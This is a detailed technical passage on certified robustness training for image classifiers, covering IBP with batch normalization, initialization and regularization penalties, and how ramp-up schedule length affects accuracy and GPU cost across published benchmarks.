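Mao and colleagues describe the best practice for intervals as computing the mean and standard deviation from the unperturbed images and using them to normalize the interval bounds. Both values stay fixed during the bound calculation, so normalization is an affine step. It applies the formula above to the lower and upper bounds, swapping them if γ is negative, and multiplies the interval's width by |γ| ÷ (standard deviation).

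Suppose a neuron's clean values have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and its bounds for one image are [−0.7, −0.1]. Without normalization, the neuron is inactive for that image. Normalization with γ = 1 and β = 0 changes the bounds to [−0.8, 1.6], so the neuron is unstable and can contribute to the output. Its interval is also four times as wide.

Earlier methods used batch normalization in some layers of some networks. Shi and colleagues put it after every layer except the last, and argue that both steps of the normalization help keep neurons alive. Subtracting the mean moves the intervals towards zero, so a neuron is less likely to be below zero for the whole dataset. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the spread of the bounds steady from layer to layer.

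The scaling also affects dead neurons, because it determines how far β must move to switch a neuron off. If the clean values have a standard deviation of 0.07, as in a layer with the new starting weights, a shift of −0.21 puts almost all of them below zero. After division by the standard deviation, the shift must be −3. Training can still move β that far, but it takes many more updates, during which the neuron can learn something useful.

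The drop in inactive neurons under full normalization, from 90.57% to 75.90%, fits this account. It means that the share of neurons that could still respond to an image rose from about 9% to 24%.

Full normalization preserves the signal that the small weights would lose, but it also removes most of their intended benefit. The theory of difference gain doesn't cover this effect because it assumes a network without normalization. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by a constant multiplies the interval widths and the clean standard deviation by the same constant, which cancels when the widths are divided by the standard deviation. An untrained network with full normalization therefore has nearly the same bounds whether its weights are large or small, and its gain per layer again grows as √n. The growth factor of about 12 million that Shi and colleagues measured after the first epoch came from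 a CNN-7 with batch normalization.

### Two common mistakes in the code

Mao and colleagues found two errors in published implementations of batch normalization, both of which they could detect only by reading the code.

One problem with batch normalization arises when a batch doesn't fit in memory. Programs then split it into smaller pieces and add up their gradients before updating the weights. If each piece uses its own mean and standard deviation, the statistics are as noisy as those of a small batch. The team instead computes the statistics over the whole batch first. This takes one more forward pass, which needs little compute compared with a certified training step.

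Batch normalization can also cause a problem for methods that combine several losses. Some programs compute the ordinary loss with the statistics of the current batch, but run the adversarial attack and compute its loss with running averages from earlier batches. The two losses are then computed on slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues write that this rules out mixing them, so earlier work had to put all the weight on the robust loss (κ = 0). Their code sets the statistics once per batch and uses them everywhere.

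The finished network normalizes with a mean and standard deviation calculated from the whole training set, because running averages lag behind the changing weights. Normalization with fixed statistics can be merged into the preceding affine layer, so it doesn't make verification harder.

The effect of these corrections alone is unclear. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the corrected code gave a certified accuracy of 93.18% with the published settings, compared with the 93.10% that Shi and colleagues reported. Tuning the settings raised it to 93.80%. The first comparison also shows that a different team could reproduce the recipe's result with its own code.

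### A penalty on wide bounds

Shi and colleagues add two terms to the loss during the ramp-up, one for each of the problems they had identified. The first penalizes layers whose bounds are much wider than the input's:

width penalty = (1 ÷ τm) × Σ max(0, τ − w₀ ÷ wᵢ)

Here w₀ is the average width of the input intervals, wᵢ is the average width of the bounds entering the ReLUs of layer i, and the sum runs over the m hidden layers. The tolerance τ is 0.5, so a layer adds to the penalty only when its bounds are more than twice as wide as the input intervals. With the new starting weights and no normalization, every hidden layer begins exactly at this limit, because the first convolution doubles the width and the others preserve it.

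Morawiecki and colleagues had earlier penalized the squared widths, which grow with ε even if the network stays the same. The ratio w₀ ÷ wᵢ removes most of that dependence. It also limits the size of the penalty, as the following values for a single layer show. The last column shows how strongly the penalty favors narrower bounds, measured as the change in the layer's term for a small proportional change in its width.

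| Width relative to the input | Layer's term, before averaging | Pull towards narrower bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Once a layer's bounds are very wide, its term is close to its maximum of 1 and barely changes with the width. The penalty is therefore good at keeping moderately wide bounds from growing but does little to narrow very wide ones. It acts most strongly on layers near the input, where fewer gains have multiplied. Narrowing their bounds also narrows those of every later layer, so the penalty can tighten the network progressively from the input onward.

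### A penalty on lopsided layers

The other term compares the active neurons in each layer with the inactive ones. Take the centre of each neuron's bounds before the ReLU. For layer i,

αᵢ = (sum of the active neurons' centres) ÷ −(sum of the inactive neurons' centres)

βᵢ = (sum of squared deviations, active neurons) ÷ (sum of squared deviations, inactive neurons)

where the deviations are from the average centre of the whole layer. Both ratios equal 1 when the two groups contribute equally to the layer's mean and variance. The penalty applies when either ratio is too far from 1 in either direction:

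balance penalty = (1 ÷ τm) × Σ [max(0, τ − min(αᵢ, 1/αᵢ)) + max(0, τ − min(βᵢ, 1/βᵢ))]

With τ = 0.5, each ratio can lie anywhere from 1/2 to 2 at no cost.

The penalty can be zero even when a layer has unequal numbers of active and inactive neurons. If ten active neurons are centred at 2 and twenty inactive ones at −1, the centres sum to 20 and −20, so α is 1. The squared deviations sum to 40 and 20, so β is 2, and the penalty is zero. With forty inactive neurons centred at −0.5 instead, α would still be 1 but β would be 4, and the layer would contribute 0.5 to the penalty before averaging.

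This penalty can revive neurons that no longer get a gradient from the certified loss, because it uses the bounds before the ReLU, where the gradient doesn't vanish. When inactive neurons dominate a layer and α is below 1/2, moving their centres up towards zero reduces the penalty. Batch normalization makes neurons less likely to die in the first place.

### How the penalties fade

The full objective during the ramp-up is

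loss = certified loss + λ × (width penalty + balance penalty)

λ = λ₀ × (1 − ε ÷ target radius)

The weight λ starts at λ₀ and reaches zero when ε reaches its target, after which the network trains on the certified loss alone. Like the linear bounds in CROWN-IBP, the penalties help the network through the ramp-up.

With λ₀ = 0.5 and a linear ramp, λ is 0.25 at the halfway point. On the smoothed 80-epoch ramp described earlier, it would be 0.46 after 20 epochs, 0.31 after 40 and 0.15 after 60. λ is largest while ε is small, when neurons can still settle as active or inactive before their intervals widen.

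The drawback of fading is that nothing then stops the certified loss from switching off more neurons. In the 160-epoch run, this phase lasted 79 epochs and ended with three-quarters of the neurons inactive. Few neurons in the finished networks are unstable. At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius of 2/255, Mao and colleagues put the share between 0.97% and 1.26% after IBP training with these changes. The lower figure comes from sampling points in the box and the upper one from the interval bounds.

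### What each change contributed

The CIFAR-10 schedule at 8/255 had one warm-up epoch, an 80-epoch ramp-up and 79 epochs at the full radius. Over five runs, CNN-7 with all the changes averaged 65.58% verified error, with a standard deviation of 0.32 points. The best run had a verified error of 65.03% and an error of 51.06% on unperturbed images.

In their benchmark, Mao and colleagues quote the best run. They note that published results are the best of several runs and can hardly be reproduced with the same settings, even in the original code. The average is the fairer figure to compare with the plain IBP baseline.

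Shi and colleagues then trained CNN-7 with different combinations of the changes on the same schedule. These four show the contribution of each step:

| Changes | Verified error | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.43% | – |
| Full batch normalization | 67.01% | −2.42 |
| Full batch normalization and new weights | 67.63% | +0.62 |
| Full batch normalization, new weights and both penalties | 65.58% | −2.05 |

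Batch normalization made the largest difference, accounting for 2.42 of the 3.85 percentage points between the first row and the last. That is 242 more test images with a proof out of 10,000. It is also the simplest of the changes, since most image classifiers already had it.

Adding the new weights raised verified error by 0.62 points. That is about twice the spread between runs of the full recipe, so the harm may be partly chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. The cancellation described above may explain this. With normalization after every hidden layer, the size of the starting weights has almost no effect on the starting bounds. It still affects the speed of training, because an update of a given size changes small weights proportionally more.

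The penalties then lowered the error by 2.05 points, but the new weights and the penalties together lowered it by only 1.43 points compared with full normalization alone. How much of the improvement is due to the penalties depends on whether they need the new weights to work. This can't be determined from the four rows above, because none of them has the penalties without the new weights.

The table also does not show how many epochs each change saved, because every run used the same 160-epoch schedule. The network with no changes did not collapse on this short schedule, but the changes made it more accurate. Measuring how much they can shorten the schedule would require training each combination of changes with several ramp lengths and finding where the errors match.

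### Why keep the new initialization?

The argument for the new initial weights comes mainly from deeper networks. Gains multiply across layers, so a gain of 6 per layer produces a growth factor of about 7,800 over five layers and about 3.7 × 10^15 over 20. In CNN-7, training can bring down large initial bounds within a few epochs. In a much deeper network, the bounds have to shrink further, and the certified loss gives less useful gradients while they do. Shi and colleagues found that the initialization mattered more when they trained a deeper version of ResNeXt, one of their networks with shortcut connections.

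The initialization also adds no overhead during training, and the 0.62-point loss disappeared once the penalties were added. According to Mao and colleagues, all later IBP-based methods in their benchmark use the new initialization, the penalties and full batch normalization together, so few later results test any one of the three alone.

### How strong should the penalties be?

The formulas cap the width penalty at 1 and the balance penalty at 2, so with λ₀ = 0.5 they can add no more than 1.5 to the loss. A network that gives all ten CIFAR-10 classes equal scores has a certified loss of 2.30, so the penalties can be a substantial part of the objective at the start of the ramp-up without dominating it. When the certified loss grows to hundreds or thousands, they make up a tiny part of the total. Training depends on the penalties' gradients rather than their values, but the width penalty's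 gradients also shrink when the bounds are very wide.

If the penalty weight λ₀ is too small, the certified loss can still switch neurons off, and if it is too large, training during the ramp-up mainly reduces the penalties, which favor narrow bounds and balanced layers whether or not these improve image classification.

The best penalty weight probably differs between datasets. Mao and colleagues use 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but 0.2 on TinyImageNet, where the penalties can then add at most 0.6 to the loss. The certified loss is 5.30 when all 200 classes score equally, so the penalties have much less influence on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues kept these weights fixed while tuning other settings, but Kaulen and colleagues search over the weight of the ramp-up penalties together with the lengths of the warm-up and ramp-up. A joint search makes sense because λ depends on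 ε, so a longer ramp also keeps the penalties active for more epochs.

The effect of another penalty in the benchmark, L1 regularization, depended on the radius. This penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, multiplied by a small constant. With a constant of one millionth, it raised the certified accuracy of IBP on CIFAR-10 from 55.45% to 55.99% at 2/255, but lowered it from 35.28% to 34.36% at 8/255. A badly chosen constant can thus lower certified accuracy by nearly a point, a large part of the 1.43 points that the new weights and ramp-up penalties gained together.

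## How much of the training cost came from the schedule?

The long schedule accounted for most of the computing time. Training the large DeepMind network on CIFAR-10 with plain IBP for 3,200 epochs took about 34 times as much computing time as 160 epochs of ordinary training. The extra epochs account for a factor of 20, and computing the bounds accounts for a factor of 1.7. Plain IBP seems to have gained little from most of those epochs, since later runs of 160 epochs did as well or better. Some other methods did worse on shorter schedules.

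### The time for one epoch

Shi and colleagues timed their training runs on a single graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti. For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary epoch took 30.0 seconds and an IBP epoch took 54.8. Adding the ramp-up penalties raised that to 64.0 seconds, and CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, the shortcut that removes the extra cost of many classes, took 78.5. Their full set of timings, in seconds per epoch, is:

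| Dataset | Network | Ordinary | IBP | IBP with penalties | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CNN-7 | – | 27.9 | 37.0 | 49.6 |
| MNIST | Wide-ResNet | – | 81.0 | 99.0 | 142.1 |
| MNIST | ResNeXt | – | 73.2 | 104.4 | 147.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-7 | 30.0 | 54.8 | 64.0 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet | 43.7 | 114.7 | 134.7 | 170.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | 38.7 | 102.7 | 129.6 | 183.3 |
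| TinyImageNet | CNN-7 | 282.2 | 431.4 | 500.4 | 663.8 |
| TinyImageNet | Wide-ResNet | 270.2 | 399.8 | 464.6 | 592.1 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNeXt | 197.2 | 430.5 | 626.3 | 883.1 |

The MNIST runs had no ordinary warm-up, so there is no ordinary epoch time to compare. On the other two datasets, an IBP epoch took between 1.5 and 2.7 times as long as an ordinary one. The ratio for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 was 1.83, close to the 1.87 that Xu and colleagues measured on different hardware.

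CROWN-IBP is much slower without loss fusion. On CIFAR-10 with four GPUs, Xu and colleagues timed an epoch of CNN-7 at 56.05 seconds without loss fusion, 33.40 with it and 22.23 for plain IBP. A shorter schedule wouldn't have reduced the memory that CROWN-IBP needed without loss fusion, which was 20.5 GB, against 7.1 GB for plain IBP. On TinyImageNet, it ran out of memory at a batch size of 100.

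### The cost of whole runs

The cost of a run is simply

cost = number of epochs × average time per epoch

The average is needed because epochs take longer in some phases of a schedule than in others. In the 160-epoch recipe with all of Shi and colleagues' changes, for example, the warm-up epoch and the 80 ramp-up epochs take 64.0 seconds each, because the penalties require bounds even during the warm-up. The other 79 epochs take 54.8 seconds each. The total is about 9,513 seconds, close to the published estimate of 9,512.

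The table compares whole runs on CIFAR-10. For the runs on four cards, it multiplies the running time by four.

| Method | Epochs | GPU-seconds | GPU-hours | Average per epoch, GPU-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 160 | 4,800 | 1.3 | 30.0 |
| Plain IBP | 160 | 8,748 | 2.4 | 54.7 |
| IBP with all the changes | 160 | 9,512 | 2.6 | 59.5 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 160 | 10,641 | 3.0 | 66.5 |
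| Plain IBP | 3,200 | 40,496 × 4 = 161,984 | 45 | 50.6 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2,000 | 52,362 × 4 = 209,448 | 58 | 104.7 |
| CROWN-IBP without loss fusion | 3,200 | 91,288 × 4 = 365,152 | 101 | 114.1 |

Shi and colleagues say their recipe cuts total GPU time by a factor of 20 to 60. The top of that range is an estimate based on the run in the table with the most GPU time. Adding the 51% overhead that Lyu and colleagues reported for their new activation function gives about 551,000 GPU-seconds, or 58 times the total for the short recipe. Compared with the 3,200-epoch run of plain IBP, the reduction is a factor of 17.

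### Separating the epochs from the bounds

Dividing the cost of one run by the cost of another splits the difference into two factors:

relative cost = (ratio of epochs) × (ratio of average times per epoch)

Neither Shi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues published this split, but it follows from their totals. Compared with 160 epochs of ordinary training:

| Long run | Factor from epochs | Factor from bounds | Total |
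|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP, 3,200 epochs | 20 | 1.7 | 34 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, 2,000 epochs | 12.5 | 3.5 | 44 |
| CROWN-IBP without loss fusion, 3,200 epochs | 20 | 3.8 | 76 |

If computing the bounds had taken no time, the 3,200-epoch IBP run would have been 41% shorter, at 96,000 GPU-seconds. Cutting the run to 160 epochs at the same speed would have made it 95% shorter, at about 8,100 GPU-seconds. For CROWN-IBP without loss fusion, eliminating the time spent on bounds would have saved more, 74%, but still less than cutting the epochs.

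Zhang and colleagues used 320 warm-up epochs, 1,600 ramp-up epochs and 1,280 epochs at the full radius. With the CNN-7 timings above, those phases of an IBP run would take about 9,600, 87,700 and 70,100 seconds respectively. Shortening the ramp-up alone to 80 epochs would therefore only halve the training time. The 160-epoch schedule saved so much time because it shortened every phase, including the full-radius phase, in which ε no longer changes.

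Xu and colleagues' run divides in much the same way. Their epoch times reproduce the published total exactly if the run had 100 warm-up epochs, 800 ramp-up epochs and 1,100 epochs at the full radius:

100 × 11.89 + 800 × 33.40 + 1,100 × 22.23 = 52,362 seconds

The appendix to their paper lists 200 warm-up epochs, but the phases would then add up to 2,100 epochs rather than the stated 2,000. If the warm-up lasted 100 epochs, the total matches, and the ramp-up took 51% of the running time.

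### The choice of baseline

The factor of 20 depends on comparing 3,200 epochs with 160, and nothing about ordinary training makes 160 the right number. It is the length of the short IBP schedule. Changing the baseline changes the factor from epochs, while the factor from bounds stays the same as long as the baseline is ordinary training. For the 3,200-epoch run of plain IBP:

| Compared with | Factor from epochs | Factor from time per epoch | Total |
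|---|---|---|---|
| 70 epochs of ordinary training | 46 | 1.7 | 77 |
| 160 epochs of ordinary training | 20 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 3,200 epochs of ordinary training | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 160 epochs of plain IBP | 20 | 0.93 | 19 |
| 160 epochs of IBP with all the changes | 20 | 0.85 | 17 |

The schedule's share of the overhead depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. If the baseline is an ordinary classifier also trained for 3,200 epochs, the schedule adds nothing and the bounds account for the whole overhead, although training an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 for that long would be unusual.

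The last two rows are more useful for choosing between IBP schedules. Both runs in each row compute bounds, so the time this takes largely cancels out. In the last row, the short recipe takes longer per epoch than the long one, so its whole advantage comes from having fewer epochs.

### Are the timings comparable?

The long runs used different hardware and software from the short ones. Shi and colleagues list the 161,984 GPU-seconds under the original DeepMind method, but the figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who timed plain IBP on four RTX 2080 Ti cards. The original run used 32 TPU cores. The network that Zhang and colleagues timed also lacked batch normalization, which the short runs used after every hidden layer.

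These differences don't seem to matter much for plain IBP. At the speeds Shi and colleagues measured on one card, 320 ordinary epochs and 2,880 IBP epochs would take about 167,400 seconds, within 4% of the published figure.

The estimate for CROWN-IBP without loss fusion is less certain. Xu and colleagues found that one of its epochs took 4.71 times as long as an ordinary epoch. Applying their ratios to the 3,200-epoch schedule gives an average factor from bounds of 3.2 instead of 3.8, and a total factor of 64 instead of 76. The factor from epochs would still be much larger than the factor from bounds.

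The 2,000-epoch run needs a bigger correction because Xu and colleagues used four GTX 1080 Ti cards, which are older than the RTX 2080 Ti. An ordinary epoch took them 11.89 seconds, or 47.6 GPU-seconds, compared with 30.0 on the newer card. Their hardware therefore accounts for part of the GPU time their method appears to need.

One way to correct for this is to measure each run in ordinary epochs on its own hardware. The 2,000-epoch run took as much GPU time as 4,404 ordinary epochs and the short recipe as much as 317, a ratio of 14. The ratio is about 20 in the published comparison and 22 if the GPU-seconds are divided directly.

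Multiplying by four also assumes that four cards do four times the work of one, which may not be true on small images. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues needed 3,769 seconds on four cards to train the large network with IBP, or about 15,100 GPU-seconds. Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 for 70 epochs in 1,955 seconds on one card. Zhang and colleagues used nearly eight times as much GPU time, but both MNIST schedules they describe for this network have at most 200 epochs, less than three times as many. Poor use of the four cards could explain part of the difference, as could the software.

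### Fewer epochs or smaller batches?

Most of the factor of 20 disappears if the runs are compared by weight updates. The 3,200-epoch run by Gowal and colleagues made 100,000 updates with batches of 1,600 images. The 160-epoch runs made about 62,500 with batches of 128. The ratio of epochs therefore splits again:

20 = 12.5 (larger batches) × 1.6 (more updates)

Zhang and colleagues trained on TPUs with batches of 1,024. The short schedule processed a twentieth as many images, but because its batches were an eighth of the size, it made 40% as many updates.

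Better starting weights, batch normalization and penalties may have made training easier, but smaller batches would have reduced the number of epochs even if each network needed the same number of updates. However, an update with 128 images is slightly less useful than one with 1,600.

Large batches also use hardware more efficiently. When Xu and colleagues raised the batch size for IBP from 256 to 3,000 on the same four cards, the time per epoch fell from 22.23 to 11.17 seconds. A long schedule with large batches could finish in a reasonable time on 32 TPU cores. On a single card, training time depends more on the number of images processed, so the long schedule is slow.

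### What did the extra epochs buy?

The best-known long run, by Gowal and colleagues, reached a verified error of 68.44% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 3,200 epochs. In 160 epochs, plain IBP averaged 69.43% without batch normalization and 67.01% with it after every hidden layer. Taken at face value, the extra 3,040 epochs lowered verified error by about one percentage point, less than adding batch normalization to the short run did.

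The run that reached 68.44% verified error added a loss on PGD-attacked images to plain IBP, according to Zhang and colleagues, who asked the DeepMind team about it. Without that loss, verified error was 73.52%. That difference of about five points is larger than any between the long and short schedules here. The extra loss would also have made each step slower, so the 161,984 GPU-seconds don't measure how long it takes to train a network to 68.44%. Xu and colleagues add that the 68.44% result was hard to reproduce.

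The extra loss also makes it unclear how much of the four-point improvement between the DeepMind team's 350-epoch and 3,200-epoch runs came from the longer schedule. If only the later run included the PGD loss, that loss could account for the whole improvement.

Two other comparisons match the runs more closely. All four runs used plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the same numbers of filters and hidden units. The figures for the short runs are averages over five repeats.

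| Batch normalization | Epochs | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,200 | 59.41% | 71.22% |
| None | 160 | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| After convolutions only | 2,000 | 57.95% | 69.56% |
| After convolutions only | 160 | 57.21% | 69.21% |

The 3,200-epoch result comes from Zhang and colleagues, with κ at 0 throughout, as in the short run. Their best result for plain IBP with any κ schedule was 70.81%, still worse than the short run's average. The 2,000-epoch result comes from Xu and colleagues. In both pairs, the short run had lower standard and verified errors, although the 0.35-point difference in verified error in the second pair is too small to mean much.

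The second pair is more informative because batch size can't explain the result. Xu and colleagues used batches of 256, so their run made about 390,000 updates, six times as many as the short run. It also had more epochs, but it did no better.

Both long runs also trained at a radius 10% above the test radius, while the short runs trained at the test radius. Shi and colleagues found that the larger radius made little difference. The long runs cut the learning rate by a factor of ten and the short runs by a factor of five. An unsuitable learning rate could have wasted some of the extra training.

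None of this means that the number of epochs is unimportant. Shi and colleagues also trained each version of CNN-7 for 70 epochs, with a 20-epoch ramp-up instead of 80. Going from 70 to 160 epochs lowered the verified error of plain IBP by these amounts:

| Batch normalization | 70 epochs | 160 epochs | Improvement, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.18% | 69.43% | 0.75 |
| After convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% | 1.91 |
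| After every hidden layer | 69.88% | 67.01% | 2.87 |

Lengthening a short schedule clearly helped, and it helped most with full batch normalization. With normalization after the convolutions only, the first 90 extra epochs added nearly two points, and the comparison with the 2,000-epoch run suggests that the next 1,840 added nothing. Longer training could stop helping at a different point for the fully normalized network, which nobody in these comparisons trained for thousands of epochs.

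### The TinyImageNet comparison

On TinyImageNet, Xu and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet with CROWN-IBP for 800 epochs and reached a verified error of 84.14%. Plain IBP with full normalization later reached 82.84% on CNN-7 in 80 epochs. The two runs differ in architecture and method as well as schedule, so they don't isolate the effect of the schedule, although the reduction in epochs looks even better than on CIFAR-10.

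With plain IBP on the same type of network, the verified errors were:

| Network | 800 epochs | 80 epochs, full normalization |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 87.96% | 82.84% |
| Wide-ResNet | 85.15% | 83.17% |
| ResNeXt | 87.70% | 87.10% |

The shorter runs did better on all three, by 0.6 to 5.1 points. Batch sizes were similar, at 110 or 120 images in the long runs and 128 in the short runs, so the number of updates fell by about as much as the number of epochs.

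The networks and images still differed. To save time, Shi and colleagues used a Wide-ResNet a fifth the size of the earlier one, which makes their better result more impressive. They also put normalization after every layer, while the earlier versions omitted it after some layers. For testing, Xu and colleagues cropped each 64 × 64 image to its central 56 × 56 pixels, whereas Shi and colleagues kept the whole image. The edges give a classifier more information, so cropping could account for some of the gap.

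The difference in training time is large even allowing for these complications. At the published speed of 635.5 seconds per epoch, the 400-epoch ramp-up for the larger Wide-ResNet would have taken about 71 hours on four cards. Training CNN-7 for 80 epochs with plain IBP took less than ten hours on one card.

### Methods that lost accuracy on a shorter schedule

Results for plain IBP don't apply to every certified training method. CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, for example, did about three points worse on CIFAR-10 when trained for 160 epochs than for 2,000, even though the shorter run had fuller batch normalization.

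ℓ∞-distance networks, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, are a clearer counterexample. Each neuron in these networks finds the largest absolute difference between its inputs and its weights, instead of taking a weighted sum. If every input moves by at most ε, the output moves by at most ε. The bounds therefore can't grow from layer to layer, yet the published CIFAR-10 result took 800 epochs of training.

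When Shi and colleagues shortened every part of that schedule in proportion, from 800 epochs to 160, verified error at 8/255 rose by 3.5 points, from 64.90% to 68.44%. The match with the DeepMind figure is a coincidence. This is closer to a controlled test of schedule length than any of the plain IBP comparisons, because the method stayed the same.

A second schedule may be the reason. When a neuron takes only the largest difference, its output depends on one input at a time, so most of its weights get no gradient. Training therefore starts with the p-norm, a smoother measure of distance to which all the differences contribute, and gradually raises p towards infinity, where only the largest one counts. Raising p too fast could do harm even if raising ε fast does little. But Shi and colleagues shortened both schedules together and don't report retuning the method for 160 epochs, so a better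 short schedule might recover some of the loss.

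## Do recent methods still benefit from long ramp-ups?

Longer ramp-ups may still help at the larger CIFAR-10 radius, 8/255, but the evidence doesn't separate their effect from that of other changes. The leading methods since 2022 use versions of the short recipe, usually with one warm-up epoch and a ramp-up that takes up half of a 160-epoch run. At 8/255, runs have lengthened again, to 240 or 260 epochs. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned all the main settings together in 2026, their published configurations at 8/255 had ramp-ups of 102 to 163 epochs, while one on TinyImageNet had only 25.

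### Newer losses on a short schedule

Making interval bounds tight for the whole box costs accuracy on unperturbed images. Four newer methods reduce that cost by combining IBP with adversarial attacks:

- SABR, from *Certified Training* (2022), attacks the image with PGD and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the point that the attack found.
- TAPS, from *TAPS* (2023), uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that an overestimate and an underestimate partly cancel.
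- STAPS applies TAPS to SABR's small box.
- MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), takes a weighted average of the certified loss and the loss on a PGD-attacked image.

These losses can fall below the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that a network is robust. A verifier has to prove that after training. At 2/255, interval bounds alone certified 0.62% of test images for the MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained. A complete verifier, which keeps splitting the problem until it finds an answer or runs out of time, certified 64.41%. For plain IBP, interval bounds certified 54.22% and the complete verifier certified 55.99%.

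*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a loss that compares a student network with an adversarially trained teacher. The student learns to give the attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original image, while also reducing the certified loss.

The losses changed a good deal after 2021, but the schedules changed much less. Each row of the table gives warm-up, ramp-up and total epochs, in that order, except the first, which gives only totals.

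| Run | MNIST | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, original paper | 70 | 160 | 260 | 160 |
| SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP in CTBENCH | 0 / 20 / 70 | 1 / 80 / 160 | 1 / 120 / 240 | 1 / 80 / 160 |
| Adversarial distillation | 1 / 20 / 70 | 1 / 80 / 160 | 1 / 120 / 240 | 1 / 80 / 160 |

The totals in the first row are those Kaulen and colleagues adopted for their own runs. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues used the same schedule for every certified method, including IBP and CROWN-IBP, at a given dataset and radius. Their appendix lists 8/255 for both CIFAR-10 ramps, but Melis and colleagues, who follow the same schedule, assign the 80-epoch ramp to 2/255.

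Since the 2021 recipe, the ramp has grown from 80 epochs to 120 at 8/255, and from 10 or 20 epochs to 80 on TinyImageNet. The 120-epoch ramp has almost as many weight updates as DeepMind's 1,600-epoch ramp because it uses much smaller batches.

### What did the extra epochs at 8/255 add?

Plain IBP seems to have gained little from longer training. Shi and colleagues' best network certified 34.97% of test images after 160 epochs, and Mao and colleagues' network in CTBENCH certified 35.28% after 240. The averages over repeated runs were 34.42% and 34.99%. Mao and colleagues also corrected the batch normalization, tuned other settings and used a stronger verifier, so the extra 80 epochs may account for only part of the half-point difference between the averages.

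MTL-IBP reached almost the same certified accuracy with 240 training epochs in the benchmark (35.41%) as with 260 in the original paper (35.44%). Clean accuracy was higher in the benchmark, at 54.28% compared with 53.35%.

CROWN-IBP with loss fusion is a better test because Shi and colleagues had suggested that it needed a longer schedule. It was 2.7 points behind plain IBP on their 160-epoch schedule. In CTBENCH, with 240 epochs and a 120-epoch ramp, it averaged 32.49% certified accuracy, 2.5 points behind IBP. The two comparisons used different recipes for IBP, but there is little sign that the longer schedule closed the gap.

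Adversarial distillation reached 35.84% on the same 240-epoch schedule, slightly above every method in the benchmark. Melis and colleagues also varied the teacher's schedule. Students of teachers trained for 30 epochs did slightly better than students of teachers trained for 240, at 35.84% against 35.60% with one attack method and 35.61% against 35.21% with another. The short and long teacher runs also used different optimizers, so the number of epochs may not be the reason.

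### Tuning the ramp-up along with everything else

Most of these schedules came from manual tuning or earlier papers. Kaulen and colleagues instead included the warm-up and ramp-up lengths in an automated search. They tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on CNN-7 using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. For each method and benchmark, they ran three searches of 100 training runs each.

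For plain IBP, the search covered twelve settings. These were the most relevant to the schedule:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Warm-up | 0 to 5 epochs |
| Ramp-up | 10 epochs to 75% of the run |
| First learning-rate cut | Up to half the run's length after the ramp-up ends |
| Training radius | 1 to 2 times the test radius |
| κ at the start | 0 to 1 |
| κ at the end | 0 to its starting value |
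| Weight on the ramp-up penalties | 0 to 1 |

Earlier work had used at most one warm-up epoch. Kaulen and colleagues also brought back the κ schedule, which the short recipe had dropped by training only on the certified loss.

The search aimed for both clean accuracy and certified accuracy, which conflict, so it produced a Pareto front, the set of networks for which no other network is at least as good on both and better on one. Running a complete verifier on every network would have taken too long, so the team used bounds that were faster to compute during the search and ran the complete verifier only on networks from the final front.

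At 8/255, the faster bounds used in place of the complete verifier ranked the plain IBP networks on the front in the same order as the verifier. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.33, so the settings found for that method and radius deserve less confidence.

### Which ramp lengths did best?

Kaulen and colleagues published up to three configurations for each method and benchmark, one from each end of the front and one from the middle. Their ramp-ups were:

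| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255, of 160 epochs | CIFAR-10, 8/255, of 260 epochs | TinyImageNet, of 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67–89 | 129–163 | 51–80 |
| CROWN-IBP | 54–74 | 111–162 | 59–65 |
| SABR | 104–108 | 102–147 | 25–44 |
| MTL-IBP | 74–83 | 111–160 | 86–87 |
| CTBENCH, for comparison | 80 | 120, of 240 | 80 |

At 8/255, all twelve ramps were longer than the 80 epochs of the 2021 recipe, and eight were longer than the 120 in CTBENCH. At 2/255, SABR's ramps were clearly longer than 80 epochs, CROWN-IBP's were shorter, and the other two methods stayed close to 80. On TinyImageNet, eight of the eleven ramps were shorter than 80 epochs. No ramp reached the upper limit of the search, which was 195 epochs in the 260-epoch runs and 120 in the others.

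These twelve networks are not independent evidence for a long ramp at 8/255, because Bayesian optimization tries many settings close to ones that have already worked. Networks on the same front can therefore have nearly identical settings. For instance, SABR's three ramps at 2/255 were 104, 105 and 108 epochs.

A longer ramp also doesn't always increase ε more slowly, because the training radius varied too. Plain IBP's longest ramp took 163 epochs but ended at 1.47 times the test radius, or about 11.7/255. On the smoothed curve described earlier, ε passes 8/255 after about 121 epochs of that ramp. The CTBENCH schedule reaches 8/255 after 120 epochs.

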